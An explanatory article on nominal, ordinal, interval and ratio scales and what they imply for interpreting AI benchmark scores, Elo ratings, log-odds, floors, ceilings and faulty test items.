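# Ordinal, interval and ratio scales in the measurement of AI capability

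## What are nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales?

A scale of measurement is a rule for assigning numbers to things, such as kilograms to parcels, degrees to temperatures or places to runners in a race. How much information the numbers carry depends on the scale. A parcel of 20 kilograms weighs twice as much as one of 10, but the runner in fourth place did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner in second. The four types of scale, from least to most informative, are nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. The types matter for artificial intelligence because people use percentages of correct answers, ratings and indices to claim that one model is twice as capable as another, or that progress is speeding up. Whether the numbers can support such claims depends on the type of scale they form.

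The four names come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He was replying to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members finished about as divided as they began. One of them held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add two sensations together. Stevens thought the dispute was really over the word "measurement", which he defined very broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Different rules produce different scales, and he classified the scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve every purpose they served before. Such changes are called admissible transformations. For example, converting lengths from inches to centimetres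 is admissible, but squaring them is not.

### The four types

Write x for the old number and x′ for the new one.

On a **nominal** scale the numbers are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. Any one-to-one substitution x′ = f(x) is admissible, since two players can swap numbers at the start of a season and the numbers will still identify them. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes an AI example for each of Stevens' types, and its nominal example is a model's architecture, the general design of its neural network. One can code the Transformer, convolutional and recurrent designs as 1, 2 and 3, but an average architecture of 2.3 is meaningless. Stevens conceded that many people would find it absurd to call this kind of numbering measurement, and he did not argue with them.

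An **ordinal** scale records only order, so its admissible transformations are all the order-preserving ones, x′ = f(x), where f always increases. The usual example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. A mineral that scratches another gets the higher number. If we replace 1, 2, 3, …, 10 with their squares 1, 4, 9, …, 100, the mineral with the higher number still scratches the other. The gaps between neighbours, which were all 1, now range from 3 to 19, so the size of a gap carries no information about hardness. Perrier's AI example is a place on a leaderboard such as GLUE or HELM, two collections of language tests. The ranking shows that model A is better than model B, but not by how much. Perrier also points out that a system may win on some tasks and lose on others, in which case there may be no single ranking to express in numbers.

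On an **interval** scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in what is measured. The admissible transformations are x′ = ax + b with a greater than 0, which change the unit and move the zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related this way (°F = 9/5 × °C + 32), and so are the dates of two calendars. Perrier's AI example is a "hypothetical" capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. "Hypothetical" is the right word, because showing that any actual score of this kind has equal intervals takes a good deal of argument.

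A **ratio** scale has a non-arbitrary zero, so only its unit can be changed (x′ = ax, with a greater than 0). Length, mass and duration are ratio scales. Perrier's AI examples are training time, energy consumption and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The last is a count, and counts are sometimes classified differently. Stevens treated counting eggs or pennies as the foremost ratio scale, but Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, assign counts to a stricter type, the absolute scale, where the only admissible transformation is x′ = x, because nobody chooses the unit in "there are seven people in this room". Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, also place probability on an absolute scale, since a certain event must have the value 1. The difference doesn't matter here, because every claim that makes sense on a ratio scale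 also makes sense on an absolute one.

The scale types are nested by the transformations they allow. Multiplying by a constant is a special case of ax + b, which is a special case of an increasing function, which is a special case of a one-to-one substitution. The fewer transformations a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry. Stevens used this to develop a procedure for identifying an unfamiliar scale. If adding a constant to every value does no harm, the scale is not a ratio scale. If it still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale either. If any two values can be swapped, it is nominal.

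### Meaningful statements

Suppes and Zinnes built on this by defining a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it.

Take two afternoons, one at 10 °C and one at 20 °C. "The second was twice as hot as the first" is true of the Celsius figures. In Fahrenheit the same afternoons come to 50 and 68 degrees, a ratio of 1.36, and the statement is false. Since Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally good records of the weather, the statement is meaningless in the technical sense. (On the Kelvin scale, which does have a natural zero, the ratio is 293.15 to 283.15, so the second afternoon was about 3.5% hotter.) Now compare two differences instead: "the rise from 10 to 30 degrees was twice the rise from 10 to 20". In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, the rises are 36 and 18, and the first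 is still twice the second. It has to come out that way on any interval scale, because the constant b cancels in each difference and the factor a cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{(ax_1+b)-(ax_2+b)}{(ax_3+b)-(ax_4+b)}=\frac{x_1-x_2}{x_3-x_4}$$

If the scale were only ordinal, squaring would also be admissible. The figures 10, 20 and 30 would become 100, 400 and 900. The rise from the first figure to the third was double the rise from the first to the second, but after squaring the rises would be 800 and 300, a ratio of about 2.7.

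Suppes and Zinnes allow that one can repair a "meaningless" sentence by naming the scale. "In Fahrenheit, today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's" is true or false, but its truth depends partly on where the Fahrenheit scale has its zero. They also warn against banning whole operations, such as addition, from a type of scale. "Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures add up to more than Wednesday's" fails the test. It is true when the temperatures are 1, 2 and 2 degrees, but false after a one-degree shift of the zero makes them 0, 1 and 1. "January was warmer on average than February" also involves adding temperatures, but it passes because the shift moves both averages equally. Hand's *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces a long dispute over whether Stevens' types should limit the statistics one may compute, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio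 Typologies Are Misleading*, object to the typology as a guide for statistical software. One can apply the test to a sentence without taking a side in this dispute.

### Two more types

Two other types turn up constantly in AI evaluation, usually without their names.

The first is the **difference scale**, x′ = x + c, where the unit is fixed and only the zero can change. Taking logarithms of a ratio scale produces one. For example, switching from kilograms to grams multiplies every mass by 1,000, which adds 3 to its base-10 logarithm. One step up that logarithmic scale always means ten times the mass. So "A is 2 above B" is meaningful on a difference scale, while on an interval scale that gap is meaningful only in comparison with another gap. Bradley-Terry strengths provide an AI example. They are positive numbers v assigned to competitors so that A beats B with probability v(A) / (v(A) +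 v(B)). Multiplying every strength by the same constant doesn't change these probabilities, so the strengths form a ratio scale, as Suppes and Zinnes note, and their logarithms form a difference scale.

The second is the **log-interval scale**, x′ = ax^b, where a and b are positive, which Stevens added in 1959 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Three squares with sides of 1, 2 and 4 metres have areas of 1, 4 and 16 square metres. If the "size" of a square could mean either its side or its area, the second square could be two or four times the size of the first. On either reading, though, size grows by the same factor from the first square to the second as from the second to the third. In AI, someone might have an interval-scale ability score θ and publish e^θ. Changing the unit and zero of θ turns e^θ into a(e^θ)^b, so the published number is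 log-interval, and "twice" has no fixed meaning on it. The psychometrician Benjamin Wright (1997), in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, remarks that one can turn any interval scale into a ratio scale by choosing an origin and exponentiating. That seems too quick, because it works only if something has also fixed the unit.

In principle there are infinitely many scale types, but Narens and Luce (1986) showed why so few matter. They proved that if a structure is measured onto the real numbers and is rich in symmetries but not too redundant, its scale must be ratio, interval or a type between the two. Difference and log-interval scales are not real exceptions, since a difference scale is the logarithm of a ratio scale and a log-interval scale is the exponential of an interval scale.

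| Scale type | Admissible transformation | Meaningful claim | Meaningless claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | f(x), one-to-one | A and B share an architecture | A's architecture is higher than B's |
| Ordinal | f(x), increasing | A ranks above B | A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C |
| Interval | ax + b | A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C | A scores twice as high as B |
| Log-interval | ax^b | A exceeds B by the same factor as B exceeds C | A scores twice as high as B |
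| Difference | x + c | A is 2 points above B | A scores twice as high as B |
| Ratio | ax | Training A took twice the energy of training B | Training A took 500 (no unit) |

### The score and the ability

Suppes and Zinnes insist that to determine the scale type of a list of numbers, one has to know which relations among the measured things the numbers represent. The same numbers can therefore be a ratio scale of one quantity and a much weaker scale of another.

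The height of the mercury in a thermometer, measured in millimetres, is a ratio scale of length, but it is an interval scale of temperature only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. The physicist Ernst Mach noticed that different fluids expand at rates that are not linearly related, so at most one family of them can be expanding evenly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until somebody picks a standard.

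Tests of AI systems are in much the same position. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, and that model A solves 40 of them and model B solves 80. B solved twice as many tasks, whatever unit we choose. If the benchmark's makers drop 30 easy tasks that both models solved, the scores become 10 and 50, and B has five times as many. If they instead add 100 easy tasks that both models solve, the scores become 140 and 180, and the ratio is about 1.3. Neither model has changed in these examples, and the gap stays at 40 only because both models solve every task removed or added. Adding 20 tasks to the original test that only B can solve would widen the gap to 60, and adding 50 that only A can solve would reverse the order. The count is a ratio scale of tasks solved on a given test, but counting more carefully won't show whether it is a ratio, interval or merely ordinal scale of ability.

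In 1946 Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. By 1959, Wright reports, he was listing counts as ratio scales and raw test scores as ordinal, with a question mark after the suggestion that even standardised scores are interval. Wright argues that right answers differ in size, as apples do, so counting them does not add up equal amounts of anything. Luce and Suppes write that ability testing counts the correct items and adjusts the count to a reference population, and that nobody has supplied axioms that tie the result to an attribute. Perrier applies the distinction to AI by separating the raw benchmark score, which is a reading on an instrument, from the capability inferred from it with a statistical model. These objections do not make raw scores useless. Suppes and Zinnes call an instrument with unjustified readings a "pseudopointer",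 but admit that psychologists use too many of them to safely dismiss them as useless.

### Odds, log-odds and the scores in use

Several AI scores are based on probabilities converted to odds or log-odds. If a model solves a task with probability p, the **odds** of success are p / (1 − p), and the **log-odds** are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
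| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

Converting probabilities to log-odds preserves their order but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The step from 0.80 to 0.90 is slightly larger than the step from 0.90 to 0.99 in probability (0.10 against 0.09), but only about a third of the size in log-odds (0.81 against 2.40).

The simplest AI score is percent correct, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. When a task has no single right answer, developers often have people or another AI model rate the output on a scale such as 1 to 5. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, is the logarithm of a Bradley-Terry strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, or a 91% chance, of winning a comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results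 on many benchmarks into one number using a statistical model similar to item response theory. A time horizon, the measure associated with the evaluation organisation METR, is the task length at which a system's estimated chance of success falls to a stated level, usually 50%, where the log-odds are zero. Task length here means the time a human would take to do the task.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text on average, in nats or bits (units of information based on natural and base-2 logarithms). One nat is about 1.44 bits, so changing the unit only multiplies the loss by a constant, as on any ratio scale. Researchers also report perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats. When the loss halves from 2 nats to 1, perplexity falls by nearly two thirds, from 7.4 to 2.7.

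## Does a score's scale type limit the statistics one may compute?

Stevens thought that it does, and his 1946 paper lists the "permissible statistics" for each type of scale. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about that list ever since. For a nominal scale, Stevens allowed only counts of cases, the mode (the most common category) and some tests of association between categories. For an ordinal scale, he added the median and percentiles. He required at least an interval scale for the mean and the standard deviation, and a ratio scale for the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* shows that by 1959 he had extended the list to significance tests and placed the t-test and the F-test, which compare means, at the interval level.

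His criterion was that a statistic should still hold after any transformation the scale admits. The middle item in a ranking stays in the middle however one stretches the gaps, but an item at the mean is sure to stay there only if the transformation has the form ax + b. Suppose a grader scores five answers from model A and five from model B, and we know only that better answers get higher scores.

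| | Scores | Mean | Base-2 logarithms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 4, 8, 512 | 105.4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 | 3 |
| Model B | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 | 99.2 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |

Model A has the higher mean score, but model B has the higher mean when the scores are replaced by their logarithms. The logarithms put the ten answers in the same order, so they are an equally good record of which answers are better. A rank-sum test gives the same result on both sets of numbers. It compares each of A's answers with each of B's and counts the pairs in which B's is better. B's answer is better in 20 of the 25 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the models were equally good.

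The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses ranks, but its result can change when the scores are replaced by their logarithms. A researcher might use it if the models answered the same five questions, in the order listed. The test ranks the five differences between the models by size. A wins only on the last question, where the difference is the largest of the five in the scores (256) but the smallest in the logarithms (1). Taking logarithms therefore reduces the sum of the ranks in A's favour from 5 to 1, out of a total of 15.

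Stevens was less strict than his list implies. He admitted that most scales in psychology are ordinal, that "illegal" averages of ordinal scores often lead to "fruitful results", and that banning them would probably do no good. He asked for caution because such averages are wrong to the extent that the scale's intervals are unequal. The textbooks that adopted his list were stricter. Velleman and Wilkinson recall charts inside the back cover where students could look up the right test for each scale type, and statistical programs that would not run any other test.

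### Football numbers

The most famous objection to Stevens is a humorous story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953). Its Professor X teaches that nobody may average test scores, because they are ordinal, but he secretly averages them himself. After retiring, he sells two-digit football numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team complains that its numbers are too low, and the professor hears that someone has tampered with the machine. He consults a statistician, who starts by averaging the whole stock. When the professor protests that these are not even ordinal numbers, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't know that", since they "don't remember where they came from".

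The stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, and the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The gap, in standard errors, is

$$\frac{54.3-50.3}{16.0/\sqrt{1600}}=\frac{4}{0.4}=10$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of a gap that large in a random sample is at most 1 in 10², or 1%. The doubting professor draws more than a billion samples himself, finds two as extreme, and puts a lock on the machine.

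The statistician in Lord's example averaged nominal numbers and reached a sensible conclusion. Gaito (1980), in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, agreed with Lord and called Stevens' rule a misconception. On this view, a t-test requires assumptions about how the numbers are distributed, not about what they measure.

Bennett (1954) was not persuaded. In *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, he argued that if the numbers on the shirts only identified players, the team could print arbitrary symbols instead and there would be nothing to average. And if players added up like their numbers, three Bob Smyths (No. 2) would equal one Joe Faguda (No. 6). He thought the freshmen had introduced a new idea, highness and lowness, that has nothing to do with telling players apart.

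The best answer came much later, in Zand Scholten and Borsboom's *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (2009). They point out that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine that issued the numbers, not the players. Swapping high numbers for low ones biases the machine, and this bias can be larger or smaller. Two machines can be combined by drawing from each in turn, which gives a mean halfway between their separate means. They use this to prove that the mean measures the bias on an interval scale, so the statistician was following Stevens's rules after all.

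That refutes the counterexample, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to ban calculations on certain data, because the same cloth numbers are nominal for one question and interval for another. Lord seems to have accepted this. Zand Scholten and Borsboom report that in a 1954 follow-up he advised nonparametric statistics, such as the rank-sum test, for anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property that does not depend on the choice of scale. They found only three citations of the follow-up, while nearly everyone in the debate cited his original joke.

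The same distinction applies to benchmark results. If model A gets 62% and model B 58% on a large random sample from a pool of questions, a significance test can show that A would probably score higher than B on the whole pool. This conclusion is about the pool, just as the statistician's was about the machine, so it doesn't need the theory of ability that a claim about how much more able A is would need.

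### Is the scale type a property of the data?

Velleman and Wilkinson used the same flexibility against Stevens. They describe a conference reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door and ticket 126 won. One guest compared 126 with her own ticket, which treats the number as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, who held ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. If he had known how fast people were arriving, he could have used the difference of 70 to work out how much later he should have arrived. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that the scale type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows, so a program cannot determine it from the data alone.

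They also argue that Stevens' categories are too neat. Percentages have a fixed minimum and maximum, so they don't fit any of his four types well, and most benchmark scores are percentages. Statistics also don't divide cleanly into ordinal and interval ones. A trimmed mean discards a share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With no trimming it is the mean, and with just under half trimmed from each end it is the median, so it is hard to say what type of scale a 20% trimmed mean requires. The statistician John Tukey had similarly argued that an instrument with small calibration errors is not strictly an interval scale, but that treating its readings as merely ordinal would discard much of their information.

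Another of their examples, from Anderson (1961), shows that "faster on average" can be ambiguous even when time is measured in hours, which are about as secure a ratio scale as exists. One can record the same process as a duration or as a speed, and the resulting statistics may lead to different conclusions. Suppose that one AI system takes 1 hour over one job and 9 hours over another, while a second system takes 4 hours over each. The second system is faster by average duration (4 hours against 5), but the first is faster by average speed (0.56 jobs an hour against 0.25).

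Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the raffle does not count against the modern theory, in which scale type depends on both the numbers and the property they represent. They are right, but the raffle is a good objection to software that makes users declare a scale type before they ask a question, which was Velleman and Wilkinson's main target. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Velleman and Wilkinson also say that an analyst who has reached a conclusion should check whether the data can plausibly form the kind of scale that the conclusion requires.

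Stevens' defenders had proposed much the same check in 1965. In *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, Adams, Fagot and Robinson argued that a statistic is appropriate only relative to a statement about it, and that the statement must pass Suppes and Zinnes' test of meaningfulness. On this view, one may still calculate the mean of the grader's scores, and "The mean of the scores is 105.4 for A and 99.2 for B" is a true report of what the grader wrote. "A's answers are better on average" fails the test, because taking logarithms of the scores reverses it, while "B's median answer is better than A's" passes. *Measured Inference*, a more recent philosophical paper, makes a similar distinction using a staff survey answered on a scale from 1 to 7. A chief executive needs no theory of measurement to infer that men and women tend to give different numbers, but does need further assumptions to infer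 that their attitudes differ.

Townsend and Ashby, who defended Stevens against Gaito in 1984, took a stricter view. In Zand Scholten and Borsboom's summary, they argued that one can calculate with nominal numbers, but the results don't refer to anything in the world. Townsend and Ashby also held that a statement "can not be almost meaningful", which Velleman and Wilkinson reject because science always works with approximations. Both positions seem tenable. A given transformation either reverses a statement or doesn't, but evidence can narrow the range of transformations worth worrying about, usually by degrees.

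### A quarrel between theories of measurement

The debate may have lasted so long because the participants meant different things by measurement. The psychologist Joel Michell called it a "clash of paradigms" in 1986, and Hand developed the idea for statisticians in 1996. Both distinguish three theories of measurement.

Stevens' scale types belong to the representational theory of measurement, in which measuring means assigning numbers to objects so that relations between the numbers match relations between the objects. Many sets of numbers usually do this equally well, so Stevens distrusted conclusions that depend on which set one uses.

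**Operational** theory defines an attribute as whatever the measuring procedure measures. Each object then has one number, with no equally good alternatives, so Stevens' reason for distrusting averages no longer applies. In **classical** theory, which Michell traces to Aristotle and Euclid, measuring means finding out how much of a quantity an object has. The quantity must be additive, but its additivity need not be observable in the objects, and Michell gives temperature as an example.

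Hand suggests that representational measurement is for understanding and operational measurement is for prediction, and that one can predict well without understanding, as a good driver may know nothing about engines. He quotes a critic, Niederée, who thinks the operational approach suits bureaucrats who need a decision rule but usually begs the question in science. Hand answers that shared conventions are useful not only to bureaucrats, and that a measure that predicts well is worth using.

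Under the operational theory of measurement, people can use a benchmark average to predict something, such as the average on next year's version of the test, without further justification. But most people who quote these averages want to say how capable a model is. The operational theory doesn't cover that claim, so they need to argue that capability has the structure their numbers imply.

### The dispute over search-engine metrics

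Computer scientists who evaluate search engines recently had the same argument. They run each engine on a set of topics, check which returned documents are relevant, score each list of results with a metric, and average the scores over the topics. One simple metric is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, argue that most of the popular information retrieval metrics are not interval scales, so comparing their averages may be meaningless. They propose computing a metric for every possible list of results, sorting the distinct values, and replacing each value with its position in the sorted order. On lists of five documents, for example, reciprocal rank can be 0, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, and these values become 1 to 6.

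The remapping can easily change which engine wins. Suppose engine X ranks its first relevant document first on one topic and fifth on another, while engine Y ranks its first relevant document second on both. X leads on mean reciprocal rank, by 0.6 to 0.5. After the remapping, X scores 6 and 2 and Y scores 5 on both topics, so Y leads by a mean of 5 to 4.

Ferrante and colleagues compared the original and remapped versions of seven metrics on several collections from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running American evaluation programme. Remapping substantially changed the order of the engines' average scores. It also changed, on average, 25% of the decisions about which engines differed significantly, making some differences significant and others insignificant. This share varied widely between significance tests.

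A quarter is a large share, so many published comparisons could depend on how a metric spaces its values. The experiment can't show that the remapped decisions are correct, because it had no independent record of which engine served its users better.

Moffat criticized the remapping in a comment that the three authors quote in their reply. He argued that the differences between an interval scale's values must match the differences in the thing measured, here the usefulness of a list to some group of users, but that the values need not be evenly spaced. If reciprocal rank matches usefulness for those users, remapping it distorts good measurements, and if it doesn't, spacing the values evenly is unlikely to help.

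Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, insist that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale. They cite the solvability axiom, which requires that if one interval is larger than another, some objects mark off the smaller interval inside the larger. They add that having a reason for one's numbers does not make them an interval scale, and that Moffat ran no experiments.

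Moffat has the stronger argument about spacing. A thermometer is still an interval scale in a house whose rooms are at 10, 11 and 20 degrees. Solvability is a condition in a theorem about building an interval scale purely from comparisons of differences, and there are other ways to build one. The response also quotes Stevens as saying that the successive intervals on an ordinal scale are unequal, but it leaves out words that change the meaning. He wrote only that averages on such a scale are in error to the extent that the intervals are unequal.

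But Ferrante and colleagues are right that a rationale is not evidence. Reciprocal rank treats a move from second place to first as worth three times a move from third to second (1/2 against 1/6). Moffat's defence works only if users value the moves in that proportion, which he assumes but does not show. The remapped score has the same problem, since it makes every move of one place worth the same. Ferrante and colleagues say they meant it only to keep each metric's ordering on an evenly spaced scale, not to measure usefulness better, and nobody in the exchange measured usefulness.

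Stephen Robertson, who first raised the question of scales in this field, had already encountered a real reversal of this kind. "Blind feedback", an automatic query expansion technique, improved search results according to the arithmetic mean of one popular metric but harmed them according to the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging logarithms. Ferrante and colleagues recount that he refused to choose between the two. He argued that if there is no particular reason to believe any version of a metric has equal intervals, all the versions are equally valid, and they measure different things where they disagree. He suggested trying various transformations and treating a conclusion as robust if it holds under all of them. In the 2021 experiment, about three quarters of the significance decisions did not change under the one transformation tested.

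## Do equal gains in percent correct mean equal gains in ability?

In general they do not, because a gain in percent correct depends on how hard the questions are as well as on how much the model has improved. This is easiest to see if we pretend that we already know the models' abilities and can place the test's **items** (its questions or tasks) on the same scale. Let a model of ability θ solve an item of difficulty b with probability

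$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

This is the logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success equal θ − b. A model has a 50% chance of success on an item whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% on an item one unit easier and 27% on an item one unit harder.

Suppose three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 take three tests. Within each test, all the items are equally difficult.

| Item difficulty | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Gains in points |
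|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (medium) | 27% | 50% | 73% | 23, then 23 |
| 2 (hard) | 5% | 12% | 27% | 7, then 15 |
| −2 (easy) | 73% | 88% | 95% | 15, then 7 |

Each model is better than the one before by the same amount. If the models came out a year apart, a chart of scores on the medium test would show steady progress, but progress would seem to speed up on the hard test and slow down on the easy one.

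### A test for every curve

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which gives their designers a lot of freedom. To keep things simple, assume that a model solves every item below its ability and fails all the others. Its score is then the share of items that lie below its ability:

$$\text{score}(\theta)=F(\theta)=\frac{\text{number of items with difficulty below }\theta}{\text{number of items}}$$

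F is the cumulative distribution of item difficulties, so whoever chooses the items also chooses the curve. A test writer can make scores follow any curve that rises from 0% to 100% by writing 100 items and setting the difficulty of the first at the ability where the curve reaches 1%, the second where it reaches 2%, and so on.

For example, suppose five models have abilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If 20 items have difficulties below the weakest model's ability and 20 more fall between each model's ability and the next, the scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. If those five groups contain 5, 10, 15, 25 and 45 items instead, the scores are 5, 15, 30, 55 and 100%, and progress seems to accelerate. If the group sizes are reversed, the scores are 45, 70, 85, 95 and 100%, and progress seems to slow.

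Test designers have a little less freedom when success is a matter of probability, as on the logistic curve. The slope of that curve is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving an item. The slope is 0.25 when p is 50% and less than 0.05 when p is 95%, so a test score rises fastest when many of the items are near 50%. A designer can make progress look as slow as they like, but can't make the score rise by more than about 25 percentage points per unit of ability.

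None of this has to be deliberate. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) advises designers to look for places where models still struggle. This is sensible because a test that every model passes is of little use, but it also means that scores on new benchmarks tend to start near the bottom of the scale, however fast AI is improving.

### Sixty similar problems

Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* applies this to the popular charts of benchmark scores over time. She describes a typical benchmark as a mixed set of tasks with a rule for combining the results, and compares its scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some regions and compresses others. She thinks the scores can loosely rank models and mark milestones, but are very unreliable evidence of a slowdown or a major leap, or that AI is "more than halfway" to superhuman skill.

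Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its original three tiers contain 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points is 60 problems. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics, or the model may have learned a single skill that 60 rather similar problems all require. The score is the same either way, so one has to look at the problems to tell which happened. Once that is necessary, she argues, the benchmark is working as a collection of test cases rather than as a quantitative measure.

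The newer benchmark in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* has the same problem, which they acknowledge. Models must prove or disprove 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them from 652 problems on a website he runs, and calls the selection "very personal and subjective". Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. He says a single new insight might settle all seven, though this would surprise him. Settling all seven would raise a model's score by about 10 points. Another three conjectures give different answers (5, 6 and 7) to one question about colouring the plane, so proving any one of them would disprove the other two.

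Vaintrob doubts that FrontierMath scores even rank models reliably. She asks what it means if one model solves about 40% of the original problems and 20% of the especially difficult Tier 4, while another solves 60% and 5%. She attributes these figures to Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 38% and 19%, so the example is better treated as hypothetical, though the question is still fair.

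Vaintrob says she doesn't know how distorted actual benchmarks are. A designer could produce any curve, but that isn't evidence that designers have produced very misleading ones. She observes that different benchmarks don't seem to jump or level off at the same time, though they should if they all measured the same ability evenly. Jumps in the scores also don't always match her impression of which systems were notable improvements, but she calls this weak evidence because she hasn't reviewed it systematically.

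### Floors, ceilings, guessing and faulty items

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reported that the model had solved the one remaining Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. But when Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra on their 68 Erdős conjectures, it scored 3% (two conjectures), and the other four models scored 0%.

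One could use the 98% to argue that AI has nearly mastered mathematics, or the 3% to argue that it has barely started. Both scores mostly reflect where the items are. (The tests also differ in format. The Erdős benchmark requires a formal proof in the language Lean, within 72 hours and $300 per problem, so a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it.)

The four models at 0% need not be equally good at mathematics. They have hit the **floor**, where a test is too hard to show differences between models. A model that later solves four conjectures will double GPT-6 Astra's score by solving two more problems. At the **ceiling**, a model with 98% can gain only two more points, however much it improves. Scores on a saturated benchmark therefore level off whether or not AI progress does.

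Guessing raises the floor. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 20%. If c is the score from guessing and p is the share of items that the model can really solve, the expected score is

$$\text{score}=c+(1-c)\,p$$

Suppose each item on a test has five answer options, and a model guesses at random on the items it can't solve. A model that scores 36% can then solve 20% of the items, and one that scores 52% can solve 40%. The second model's score is 1.44 times the first's, but it can solve twice as many items.

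Faulty questions lower the score that a perfect model can reach. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, are flawed, and that such questions can distort the ranking of models. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. On that test, a model that rises from 90% to 95% without matching any of the key's mistakes has eliminated all its real errors, although its measured error rate has only halved, from 10% to 5%.

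Harder benchmarks can have far more faulty problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch thought most of the flags were valid. Epoch's earlier *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first three tiers. If a third of those problems were faulty and earned the model no credit, it solved three quarters of the sound ones. It also makes little sense to draw a trend line from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the uncorrected Tier 4 to GPT-6 Astra's 98%. In October, Epoch began publishing reviews of the quality of AI benchmarks, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

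A score can also depend heavily on how the test is run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models explore unfamiliar game-like environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's announcement gives the higher figure.

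### Four ways to compare 90% with 95%

Even on a test with no faulty items, people can describe the same gain in different ways. A company whose model rises from 90% to 95% can report a 5-point gain or say that it halved the model's errors. For a model that starts at 50%, an equal gain would mean reaching 55% by the first measure and 75% by the second.

| Measure | From 90% to 95% | An equal gain from 50% |
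|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 more | 50% to 55% |
| Ratio of accuracies | 1.06 times as high | 50% to 52.8% |
| Ratio of error rates | Half as many errors | 50% to 75% |
| Log-odds | 0.75 more (2.20 to 2.94) | 50% to 67.9% |

Which of two gains is larger can also depend on the measure. A rise from 50% to 60% is larger than a rise from 90% to 95% in percentage points (10 against 5) and as a ratio of accuracies (1.20 against 1.06). But it is smaller in log-odds (0.41 against 0.75) and in the share of errors it removes (a fifth against a half).

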